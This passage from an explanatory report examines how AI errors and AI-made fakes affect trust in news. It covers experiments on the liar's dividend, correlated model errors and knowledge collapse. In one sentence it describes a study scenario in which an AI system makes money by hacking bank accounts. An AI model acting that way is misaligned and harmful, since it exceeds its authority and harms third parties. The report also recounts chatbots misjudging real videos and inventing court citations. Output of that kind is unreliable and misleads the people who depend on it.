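People could also lose trust in news without catching an assistant in an error, by learning how convincing AI-generated falsehoods can be. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a field experiment with readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper. The newspaper invited subscribers by email and a small share of website visitors through a pop-up, and 17,199 people took a short quiz on pictures between 25 February and 9 March 2025.

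The treatment group saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real image and one made by AI, and had to identify the fake. The control group also saw three pairs but had to name the countries where the pictures were taken. The treatment group got 28 percent of its answers right, barely better than choosing at random among the four options, while the control group got 88 percent right.

Concern about misinformation rose by about 0.3 standard deviations in the treatment group, and trust in news fell by about 0.1. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary, so a change of 0.1 is small. Readers' trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung itself also fell, but only from 2.91 to about 2.89 on a scale that ended at 3.

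Yet in the three days after the quiz, the same readers' daily visits to the newspaper's website rose by 2.5 percent relative to the control group, or about a third of an extra visit per reader over the whole period. The increase faded over the following weeks, but an effect on subscriptions appeared later. After five months, subscriber retention was 1.1 percentage points higher in the treatment group, which had lost about a third fewer subscribers than the control group.

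Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which readers want accurate information and each outlet's reports scatter around the truth. AI fakes increase the scatter everywhere, but a careful newspaper can filter some of them out. Suppose a newspaper starts with a scatter of 1 and a social media feed with 3. Fakes add 2 to the feed but only 0.5 to the newspaper, because its journalists catch most of them. Trust in the newspaper should fall, since its scatter has risen to 1.5. But the feed's scatter has risen to 5, so the newspaper's lead has grown from 2 to 3.5 and it may attract more readers. A newspaper that caught few fakes would not get this benefit.

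The experiment also shows why the BBC's survey needs support from observed behaviour. A researcher who had only asked about trust would have concluded that the quiz hurt the newspaper. Asking readers what they would pay for news would not have helped either, since the quiz did not detectably change their answers, even though fewer of them cancelled their subscriptions.

These readers were unusual in that about 94 percent of them subscribed and they gave the newspaper almost the highest possible score for trust. The extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers' visits did not change. People who have no newspaper they trust might respond to the same lesson by giving up on news. The effect on attitudes may also be short-lived, because a survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no detectable difference in concern or trust.

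The quiz was about fake images, and the model may not apply well to assistants' mistakes. A newspaper can refuse to print a fake photograph, but it can't stop an assistant from misreporting its articles. The newspaper would keep its advantage only with readers who came to it directly.

### News that carries an AI label

An outlet may be affected differently when it uses AI itself. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon (2023) asked 1,483 Americans to read an article generated by a commercial AI system about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. All the articles carried the name of an invented outlet, "Intelligent Press". Some participants also saw a label disclosing that the outlet had used AI to produce the story.

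The label reduced trust in the outlet from 5.9 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants rated the articles about equally accurate and fair with or without the label. Trust fell most among people who already trusted news and those who knew more about how journalists work. People who did not trust news at all reacted little, perhaps because they had no trust to lose.

Both this experiment and the German one found a small fall in stated trust, but only the German one tracked what people did next. Readers in the German experiment could turn to Süddeutsche Zeitung to avoid AI fakes, whereas Intelligent Press was an unknown outlet using the technology that people were worried about. A newspaper that publishes AI summaries of its own articles could be in either position, depending on whether readers think its journalists check them.

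People may take an AI label to mean more than it does. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes earlier research in which labeling headlines "AI-generated" made them seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether or not the headlines were true and whoever had written them. The researchers attributed this to people taking the label to mean that AI had produced the content without human supervision.

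### How a familiar name lends an assistant credibility

Toff and Simon also gave some of the articles a list of the news reports they were based on. The AI label reduced trust mainly when there was no list, so links to reports by other outlets seem to make AI-written text more acceptable.

Columbia Journalism Review describes a study in which people who used AI for news scanned the citations for names such as the New York Times or CNN, often without clicking on the links. Hagar, one of the researchers, recalled participants calling this "a transitive property", meaning that because they trusted CNN, they could trust what the AI was telling them. These are participants' own accounts, so they don't show how common the habit is or how many extra errors it leads people to accept.

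Trusting a claim because an assistant cites a reputable outlet would be sensible if citations reliably showed that the outlet had reported it, but the broadcasters' audit and Oumi's test both found frequent sourcing problems. Columbia Journalism Review reports that chatbots also misattributed quotes and invented links in an experiment by its Tow Center. Citing a reputable outlet can therefore make an error more believable even if the outlet never published anything like it. Such an outlet also has the most trust to lose if the reader later discovers the mistake and remembers which outlet was cited.

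### When lower trust is a correction

A fall in trust is an improvement if it brings trust closer to the source's actual reliability. Someone who thinks an assistant is right 99 percent of the time, when it is really right 90 percent of the time, should trust it less. But if they then decide that it is right only half the time, their new estimate is further off than the old one.

By this standard, any trust a newspaper loses because an assistant misquoted it is damage, since its reporting is as good as before. Doubt about other assistants is partly justified, for the reasons above. The effect of an AI label is harder to judge. Toff and Simon's participants trusted the outlet less without finding the article less accurate. That could be reasonable, though it may look like prejudice, because they were rating an organisation, and one good article doesn't prove that an automated newsroom will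 get the next one right.

The German quiz showed most people that they couldn't recognise the fakes, so some extra concern was justified. But trust fell by a similar amount, about 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations, for each of the six outlets and platforms in the survey, including the newspaper, the public broadcasters and TikTok. It should have fallen more for places where anyone can post a fake than for places where editors check pictures. The readers' behaviour was more sensible than their survey answers, since they turned to a source whose editors check pictures.

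General warnings about falsehood are risky because most news people see is not false. *Echoes of Doubt*, an article on teaching people about generative AI, cites research showing that internet users encounter misinformation less often than commonly assumed, although public concern about it is fairly high. Suppose someone reads 100 news reports, 95 of them true, and believes 90 percent of the true ones and 60 percent of the false ones. If a warning lowers both rates by 10 percentage points, they will believe an average of 9.5 fewer true reports and 0.5 fewer false ones. If it lowers belief in false reports by 40 points and in true ones by one point, they will believe two fewer false reports and about one fewer true one. The second warning is better, but both could lower survey measures of trust in news by similar amounts.

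### Why assistants can't take all the blame for falling trust

The EBU helped run the 45 percent audit, and its media director, Jean Philip De Tender, argues in MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* that when people don't know what to trust, "they end up trusting nothing at all", which can discourage them from taking part in democracy. The audit can't support this claim because it graded answers and did not measure trust. The German experiment is evidence against the claim, at least for people who already have a newspaper they rely on.

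Trust in news was also falling before assistants could have had much effect on it. Toff and Simon cite research from 2018 and 2019 that found trust low and declining in many places, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The older causes continued after that. Politicians who dismiss true reports as fake, for example, may reduce trust whether or not assistants make mistakes.

Comparing people who do and don't use chatbots for news wouldn't show whether a chatbot's errors make people doubt other sources. Someone who has already lost faith in newspapers may turn to a chatbot instead, and the comparison would make it look as though the chatbot had caused the distrust.

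AI errors are also unlikely to have had a large effect on average trust in news so far. About 10 percent of people use chatbots for news each week. If errors lowered these users' trust by 0.1 standard deviations, as much as the German quiz did, average trust across the population would fall by 0.01 standard deviations. A survey of 2,000 people could not detect that change, because its sampling error is about 0.02. AI search summaries reach many more people, and 58 percent of Pew's participants saw at least one in a month. If trust fell by the same amount among that share of the population, the average would still fall by only about 0.06. Repeated errors could lower trust more than a single quiz did, or people could get used to them and react less each time. No experiment described here tested this by following the same people through months of ordinary mistakes.

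## The liar's dividend: experiments on false denials of true reports

Doubt about AI-made content can also help people who have something to hide. A politician caught on tape can say the recording is fake, and listeners who know how good fakes have become may believe it. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend". If assistants' accidental errors make false denials more convincing, they do harm that a count of wrong answers would not include. Experiments show that false denials can work, but they haven't tested whether accidental errors play any part.

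### How awareness of fakes could help a liar

Deepfakes are fabricated recordings or images that show people saying or doing things they never did. Chesney and Citron argued that the liar's dividend grows as the public becomes better educated about deepfakes, because people who have learned to doubt fake recordings can doubt real ones too. They also expected deepfakes to give an excuse to people who already wanted to disbelieve an accusation.

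*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats doubt about recordings as a problem in probability. Suppose a voter believes that a quarter of damaging recordings are fake. If guilty and innocent politicians would both deny a recording, a denial leaves the chance that it is fake at 25 percent. If the recording then passes a test that catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real recordings, the chance falls to about 3 percent. But if nine in ten real recordings carried a digital signature showing their origin, and this one had none, the chance would rise again to 26 percent. Signatures would therefore protect people who use them but make it harder for a witness with an ordinary phone to be believed.

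Political views, as well as such odds, can affect whether people believe a recording. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined reactions to a tweet containing a fabricated recording of Sudan's military leader, General al-Burhan. People generally distrusted it, mostly because the tweet's story clashed with their political views. They were right about this recording, but the same reasoning would have led them to reject a real one.

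### Denying a written report and denying a video

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments for *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal over an offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each main party. In four of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or falsely claimed that the report was misinformation.

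The researchers tested two versions of the claim, each based on a different idea of why it might work. One appealed to uncertainty. Their summary for the Brookings Institution, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), gives the wording of this version as "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other invoked political opponents to rally the politician's supporters.

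Against written reports, both versions of the false claim raised support for the politician compared with silence. The appeal to uncertainty raised it by 0.17 standard deviations across the experiments, and the rallying version by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people opposed the politician after silence, compared with 32 to 34 percent after a false claim. Supporters of the other party also became more favorable, but on average they moved only from strong opposition to milder opposition, which would win few of their votes.

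Video was much harder to deny. The appeal to uncertainty had no detectable effect in either video experiment. The rallying version had none in February 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, just after the midterm elections. Over the same period, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 percent, which Schiff and colleagues offer as one possible explanation. That explanation isn't very convincing, because greater awareness should have helped the appeal to uncertainty at least as much. The wording of the denials may explain part of the gap between text and video, since a politician denying a video had to allege that someone had made a deepfake, while one denying a text report only had to say that the story was false.

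Some participants may have supported the politician more without believing the denial, perhaps because people reward a politician for fighting back. Three of the experiments found no detectable change in belief in the scandal. The last experiment used a more direct question, whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44 percent when the politician stayed silent to about 36 percent after either claim.

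The remaining experiment used only text and compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. The appeal to uncertainty earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. The plain denial fell in between and was not clearly different from either. This weakens the idea that awareness of fakes helps the liar. If a plain denial works about as well, most of the benefit may come from denying the story at all. None of the five experiments varied how much participants knew or worried about fakes. Politicians were also dismissing reports as fake well before ChatGPT. In 2017, Spain's foreign minister called images of police violence in Catalonia "fake photos".

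The false claims did not detectably reduce general trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, but a plain denial also left trust lower than an apology did. This is most likely because an apology raises trust by confirming that the media got the story right. Each participant saw only one or two false claims, so the experiments can't rule out a slow decline in trust after years of exposure.

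Only one experiment tested a fact check that rejected the politician's claim, and the fact check removed the gain in support. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the gain in that experiment was only 0.08 standard deviations without the fact check.

### A deepfake claim that worked against video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected it was too early to conclude that denials don't work against video. In early 2024 they showed each of 182 people in Germany a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their speech, and told them that the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or claimed that the video was a deepfake.

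Participants who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability at about 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for those who read the apology. The deepfake-claim group was also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video. Even after an apology, participants rated one of the two clips at 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant "undecided" and 7 meant "technically manipulated". Many of them therefore doubted a real video that the politician had just acknowledged.

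The gap in leadership ratings is about one standard deviation, or ten times the gap between a false claim and an apology in the American text experiment. But by the researchers' estimate, only about a sixth of it came from belief that the video was manipulated. They measured that belief with a single survey question, which is imprecise, so the true share could be larger. Much of the rest may have come from the apology, which practically confirms that the politician was drunk at work. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so it can't show whether the deepfake claim raised the ratings or the apology lowered them.

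The two sets of results don't directly conflict, because they never made the same comparison with the same kind of evidence.

| Evidence of the scandal | False claim compared with | Effect of the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Text (Schiff and colleagues) | Silence | Support up by 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations |
| Text (Schiff and colleagues) | Apology | Support up by 0.10 |
| Video (Schiff and colleagues) | Silence | None detected in three of four tests, 0.14 in the other |
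| Video (Grohmann and colleagues) | Apology | Leadership rating up by about 1 |

The studies also differ in other ways. The German participants were mostly students who had no party loyalty to the politicians and could not vote for them, while the Americans were judging people from their own country's parties. Drunkenness at work also bears more directly on leadership than an offensive remark does. Grohmann and colleagues add that half of the American videos were somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made them harder to deny, and that deepfakes had become more realistic and better known by 2024. Any of these could matter, but the choice of comparison is the most obvious reason for the different results. An experiment that compared silence, an apology and a deepfake claim as responses to the same video would resolve much of the disagreement.

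### Netanyahu's coffee and the White House window

In March 2026, during the US and Israeli war with Iran, many people online refused to believe that videos of Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, were real. Rumours of his death were already circulating when he gave a press conference on 12 March. In one blurry frame he seemed to have six fingers, a common flaw in older AI-generated images. Fact-checkers showed that the extra finger was part of his palm. Three days later Netanyahu posted a video from a café in which he held up both hands, and viewers began asking why his coffee didn't spill. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. That count presumably includes posts that quoted the rumour to reject it.

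AI tools repeatedly misjudged the footage. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users on 13 March that the press conference clip clearly showed six fingers. Grok later called the café video a deepfake. Three expert teams analysed that video and found it very likely authentic, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1495* notes that Reuters verified where and when it was filmed. The database classes Grok's mistake as unintentional. According to NDTV (2026), Grok called another video, of Netanyahu with the American ambassador, AI-generated satire in one reply and authentic footage in another. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reports that software built to detect fakes was also inconsistent, with one tool rating the café video "96.9 percent AI-generated" while others reached the opposite conclusion.

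Users were already counting fingers when Grok gave its verdict, so Grok didn't start the doubt. Chowdhury argues that it made the doubt harder to dispel, because people took its answers as confirmation. The experiment on ChatGPT's fact checks makes this plausible, since people believed true headlines less when the chatbot called them false. But nobody measured how many people read Grok's verdicts or changed their minds because of them. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst whom Chowdhury interviewed, observed that when someone disproved one supposed sign of fakery, people moved on to the next. Many of them might have kept doubting no matter what Grok told them.

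The man in the videos wanted people to believe them, so this was not a liar's dividend in the strict sense. An episode from September 2025 comes closer. A video showed objects being thrown from an upstairs window of the White House, and the press team seemed to confirm it by telling reporters that a contractor had been doing maintenance. Newsday (2025) reports that hours later President Trump said the video had to be fake because the windows were sealed. He added, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, examined the video and reported no signs that AI had generated it. Trump may simply have been mistaken, and little was at stake, so the case shows that the excuse is easy to make but not whether it works.

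### Whether accidental errors make denials more believable

The Star's *Fake news?* (2025), an article about politicians who blame AI, links the appeal of this excuse to AI's mistakes. No experiment seems to have tested this link. The studies by Schiff, Grohmann and their colleagues concern claims that a report was false or that someone had faked a video, and didn't vary participants' experience of ordinary errors.

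How much accidental errors help a liar probably depends on the excuse. Someone who has caught an assistant giving the wrong year for a museum's opening has learned very little about whether a particular video is a deepfake, but the experience is much more relevant if a politician says that "the AI got it wrong". Suppose an AI summary correctly reports that a minister accepted an undisclosed gift, and the minister blames a chatbot error. A reader has little reason to accept the excuse if they think such summaries are wrong 5 percent of the time, but a good deal more if they think the figure is 30 percent. They could expose the lie by opening the newspaper article behind the summary, but people rarely click the links in AI summaries.

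People who dismiss a report as an AI error will sometimes be right. Assistants do invent accusations, and an innocent person is better off if the public knows that. Greater awareness of these errors is harmful overall only if it helps liars more than it helps people an assistant has falsely accused.

Grok's mistakes about Netanyahu could mislead only people who trusted Grok, whereas the excuse "the AI got it wrong" would work best on people who don't trust AI. If people trusted AI less, assistants' false verdicts would do less damage, but false excuses about AI would be more convincing.

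The closest evidence on the excuse of an AI error comes from studies of blame. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* describes a survey experiment in which 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed the government less for administrative errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame rating of 78, compared with 45 for the user. But Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy found no support for the shifts in blame they had predicted when judges followed or rejected an algorithm's advice. These studies suggest that AI can sometimes take some of the blame, but because AI was really involved in every scenario, they don't show whether people would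 believe someone who falsely claimed an AI error.

However, participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, said they trusted chatbots less after getting false answers, and one had "switched back to normal 'googling'". If this distrust is mostly limited to chatbots and leads people to better sources, it may make them harder to fool with a false denial.

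To test the link, researchers could have people use an assistant that gives half of them several wrong answers, and then reveal the errors. Everyone would then read a true report about a politician, presented as an AI summary of a newspaper article. The politician would stay silent, deny the report plainly or blame an AI error. The researchers would test whether blaming AI gains more support and belief among people who had just seen the assistant make mistakes. They would also need some false reports, to check whether seeing the mistakes made people better at judging denials or just more willing to accept them. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a related design in which some participants learn that a platform's labels for AI content can be wrong, and then rate the accuracy and trustworthiness of four posts.

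Such a test would have to be large. Suppose blaming AI normally raises support by 0.2 standard deviations, about as much as the false claims did in the American text experiments, and experiencing errors increases that effect to 0.3. Even a simplified version comparing only silence and the AI excuse would need about 12,500 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly as many as Schiff and colleagues recruited for all five of their experiments.

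## Models and written records: whether errors cancel, spread or persist

The harm that errors do across a population depends partly on whether they point in the same direction. Suppose 10,000 people each estimate a quantity, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10. High and low guesses mostly cancel, so the average will typically be off by only about 0.1 (10 divided by the square root of 10,000). If everyone instead consults an assistant whose answer pushes their estimate up by 1, the average will be too high by about 1, however many people take part. This shared error is too small for any of them to notice, but it distorts the average about ten times as much as all their individual errors combined.

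Errors that cancel out do less harm only when the outcome depends on an average, such as a market price or a forecast that pools many opinions. A voter who relied on a deadline that was too late still misses the chance to vote, even if the assistant gave someone else a date that was too early. If 1,000 people act on wrong answers about their own affairs, the immediate harm is about the same whether their answers were wrong in the same way or in different ways. A shared error leaves fewer people who could point it out, but journalists and developers are more likely to notice it, and one fix can correct it for everyone.

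Most real errors are partly shared. A correlation of 0 means that two sources' errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together. If every pair of sources has the same correlation r, an average of n sources is about as accurate as an average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Ten people whose errors correlate at 0.2 are equivalent to between three and four independent people. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding a thousand more would not bring the total to 1.5. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for combining different models. If their errors are equally correlated, the chance of a wrong result can level off well above zero, however many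 models are added.

### How often different assistants make the same mistake

If ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude made unrelated mistakes, people who used different assistants could correct one another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a dataset of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In another dataset, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often than others. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

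One wrong option is usually more tempting than the rest, so people taking the same tests would also agree on wrong answers more often than chance. These figures therefore don't show that models share errors more than people do. Some of the agreement may come from flawed tests rather than from model errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer because the test was flawed. As in Oumi's test of AI Overviews, mistakes in the answer key make up a larger share of a model's recorded errors when the model makes few of its own, which could explain part of the high agreement among the best models.

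Newer models also share many errors. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without web access on questions that legal experts had reviewed. When models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among the models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 75 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

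Models share fewer errors when there are many ways to be wrong. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for academic references and searched for them in three scholarly databases. Between 11.4 and 56.8 percent of each model's references appeared to be invented. But of the works that at least three models cited, 95.6 percent were real. A model can combine words and names in many ways when it invents a title, so two models are unlikely to invent the same one.

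Models share some of the names they invent in computer code, but not all. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) describes errors in the programming language Rust. Of the invented module names, 55 percent came from more than one model, compared with 25 percent of other invented items. Module names follow conventions, so two models can easily invent the same plausible name.

*HalluScore* (2026) reports how often models fail on the same questions, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. The overlap was as high as 69.8 percent between two models from the same family, but often below 35 percent between GPT-5 and other models. A model with few errors has fewer to share, so this low overlap does not necessarily contradict the finding that accurate models agree more. Two assistants may rarely fail on the same question and still give the same wrong answer when they do.

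Asking a second assistant is therefore a good way to catch an invented reference, but a weaker check on a factual question with one tempting wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues' advice to compare AI tools thus has limits, especially since many assistants also search the same web pages.

### Whether shared errors reach people

A mistake that every assistant makes affects public opinion only if people adopt it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. On 568 questions with known outcomes, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

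Some of the correlation between the models' errors comes from how Spiro measured error. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from the predicted probability, so a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50 percent chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. The human range comes from other research, so it may not be directly comparable with the models' correlation.

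To see whether people had absorbed the models' errors, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The human forecasts moved toward the models' predictions, but they also moved toward the truth. After accounting for that, Spiro estimated that they had moved 2.3 percent of the remaining distance toward the models, with a 95 percent interval of −2.7 to 7.3 percent. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them, unlike people who ask an assistant about something they know little about.

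People also made the same errors as one another before assistants existed. In the surveys on vaccination and poverty that Kazeev and Phan cite, the typical respondent was wrong in a particular direction. Spiro looked at questions settled before ChatGPT's release and found that human errors followed much the same pattern across five subject areas as the models' errors. This suggests that models learned some of their biases from people, although five subject areas are too few to establish much. An assistant makes public opinion less accurate on a question only if the shared error it introduces is larger than the one it replaces.

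### A model of AI answers that feed back into beliefs

An assistant's answers influence what people write, and developers train later models on that writing. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop mathematically. Each person starts with one noisy but unbiased piece of evidence about an unknown quantity. The best collective estimate is the average of all the evidence, but nobody sees all of it. People repeatedly replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they pay attention to. They eventually agree, but the consensus gives too much weight to the most influential people's evidence. The "learning gap" is the distance between this consensus and the best estimate.

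Acemoglu and colleagues then add an AI aggregator, representing a system like a chatbot. In each round, its new output is ρ times its old output plus (1 − ρ) times a weighted average of people's current beliefs. The weights reflect whose views the training data contain. A low ρ means fast retraining, because the output follows current beliefs closely. People give weight β to the aggregator's output and the rest to their usual contacts.

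For their main results, Acemoglu and colleagues divide the population into a majority and a minority, each talking mostly among themselves. Suppose the majority is two-thirds of the population, and people are ten times as likely to connect within their group as across groups. Ideally, the majority's evidence would make up 67 percent of the consensus. Without AI, it makes up 78 percent, because majority views circulate and reinforce one another. The table puts example values into their formula, with everyone giving the aggregator a weight of 0.2.

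| | Majority's share, slow retraining (ρ = 0.9) | Majority's share, fast retraining (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | 78% | 78% |
| Training weights match the population | 69% | 72% |
| 90% of training weight on the majority | 88% | 84% |

When the training weights match the population, the aggregator brings the consensus closer to the ideal because it gives the minority more influence than the social network does. Slow retraining works better because the output stays close to its first version, which is based on the evidence people had before they influenced one another. But if the weights are badly skewed, slow retraining preserves the mistake.

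The central theorem concerns whether developers who don't know how segregated a society is, or how much each group relies on AI, can find one set of training weights that shrinks the learning gap across a whole range of such conditions. If ρ is above some threshold, a range of weights will do so. Below it, essentially none will, so developers can't choose weights in advance that are sure to help. Fast retraining can still help, as it does in the example when the weights match the population. The proof assumes strong segregation. With a majority twice the size of the minority, people must be at least four times as likely to connect within their group as outside it, and the range must include societies where they are more than forty times as likely.

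When one group is a two-thirds majority, giving it more than 80 percent of the training weight always increases the learning gap. Favouring the minority can help when segregation is moderate, but it overcorrects when segregation is low and can backfire when segregation is high.

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global aggregator with local ones, which could be specialist AI systems or local newspapers. Each local aggregator covers one topic and trains only on the group with first-hand evidence about it. In the model, local aggregators improve learning on every topic, and replacing them with a global one worsens learning on at least one topic. This result follows largely from the assumptions that the informed group relies most on its local aggregator and that the aggregator is trained on the right group, whereas a real specialist source can rely on the wrong people.

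The model leaves out two things that matter for accidental errors. Its aggregator never makes anything up, so it can only err by giving some people's evidence too much weight. No new evidence arrives after the start, so the model also leaves out the main benefit of fast retraining, which is that newer information can correct outdated answers, such as an assistant still naming Pope Francis as the living pope in May 2025.

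### What happens when the assistant adds a small bias

A simpler calculation, which is only an illustration and does not come from any of the published models, includes both a biased assistant and fresh evidence. In each round, people give weight β to an assistant that repeats the current average belief plus a bias b. They give weight γ to fresh, accurate evidence and the rest to what they already believe. If the average belief is wrong by x, the error in the next round is

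(1 − β − γ)x + β(x + b) = (1 − γ)x + βb.

New evidence removes a share γ of the old error, and the assistant adds βb. The error stops changing when the amount removed equals the amount added, which happens when the error is βb/γ. With β = 0.2 and b = 1, the long-run error is 2 if γ is 0.1 and 0.5 if γ is 0.4.

The error of 2 is twice the assistant's own bias because the assistant adds its bias to beliefs it has already distorted. If it instead reported the truth plus the same bias, the long-run error would be βb/(β + γ), which is about 0.67 when γ is 0.1 and can never exceed 1. An assistant that draws on independent records is therefore much safer than one that reflects what people currently say, even if both have the same bias.

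The error also builds up slowly. With γ = 0.1, it reaches about 1.3 after ten rounds, so a short study would understate its eventual size. The calculation assumes that the bias always points the same way. If the bias were as likely to be negative as positive, the average belief would wander around the truth without settling on one side.

### Knowledge collapse and the effort people put in

Using an assistant could also lower γ itself if people stop looking for fresh evidence. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this possibility, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) explains and criticises their model. The model separates general knowledge, such as the principles of pathology, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis helps the patient and also adds a little to general medical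 knowledge. If an AI system supplies the diagnosis, the patient still benefits, but the doctor has less reason to do the work. General knowledge then shrinks, and the AI's answers get worse because they depend on it. Under some conditions, society's knowledge stays permanently low.

In the model, more accurate AI can eventually make society worse off because it gives people less reason to learn. This argument does not depend on AI errors, so a lower error rate would not protect against this decline, though it reduces every other harm considered so far.

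Kallel and El Louadi stress that collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply when AI improves. In their simplified version, general knowledge loses a fraction δ of its value in each period and gains λ for each unit of effort, so it settles at λ × effort / δ. Knowledge therefore eventually falls by 5 percent if people reduce their effort by 5 percent, and by half if they halve it. After a cut that large, the damage to AI answers and human understanding could push knowledge lower still. Nobody knows which case is closer to reality, because the original paper doesn't estimate how strongly effort responds. Professional standards, curiosity and legal duties could keep people working things out for themselves.

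The best evidence for the mechanism is from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite research that found that new questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Public discussion shrank, but the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. Other studies found that workers with AI tools finished tasks faster. If they use the time saved to solve harder problems and share the results, general knowledge could grow. Kallel and El Louadi also question the model's assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge itself, which seems to be one of its weakest assumptions.

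Peterson (2025), in *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse*, used an earlier simulation to examine a narrowing of knowledge like the one Wachter and colleagues fear. In it, people choose between traditional research and a cheaper AI-assisted process that favours typical views. When AI content was 20 percent cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as with no discount. That number depends on the simulation's default settings and isn't a forecast. People in the simulation can also seek out unusual sources if they think it worthwhile, which limits the damage.

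Experiments on small language models show that repeated copying can quickly lose information. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026), a simple word-prediction model learned from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later generation learned from the previous one's text. After twelve generations, the text contained only 20 percent as many rare words as at the start. Replacing 10 percent of each generation's training text with human writing raised this to 49 percent, and replacing 30 percent raised it to 75 percent. Keeping all the earlier text prevented any loss. These models are tiny compared with commercial ones, but the results support Wachter and colleagues' expectation that text systems can degrade as image systems do. The worst result requires developers to discard all human writing, which they have no reason to do.

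Le distinguishes copies that lose information from faithful copies that go out of date. More careful copying would fix the first problem but not the second. The Copilot answer that presented a 2006 vaccine trial as current is an everyday example of an outdated copy.

Someone must keep finding out what is true now, and Le uses a result from the study of cultural evolution to ask who will. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, and the effort of finding it yourself reduces that value by 0.2. People will switch to the assistant as long as it is right more than 80 percent of the time. As they switch, less new information reaches the assistant and its accuracy falls, until both options are worth 0.8. People are then no better off than if the assistant had never existed. They can do better if they check answers and do their own research when an answer fails the check. The benefit of checking makes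 the low click rates in Pew's browsing data more worrying, though many of those searches were about things not worth checking.

### Invented citations in court filings

Courts provide the most detailed public record of accidental AI errors, because opponents have a reason to check each other's citations and judges explain their decisions in writing. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

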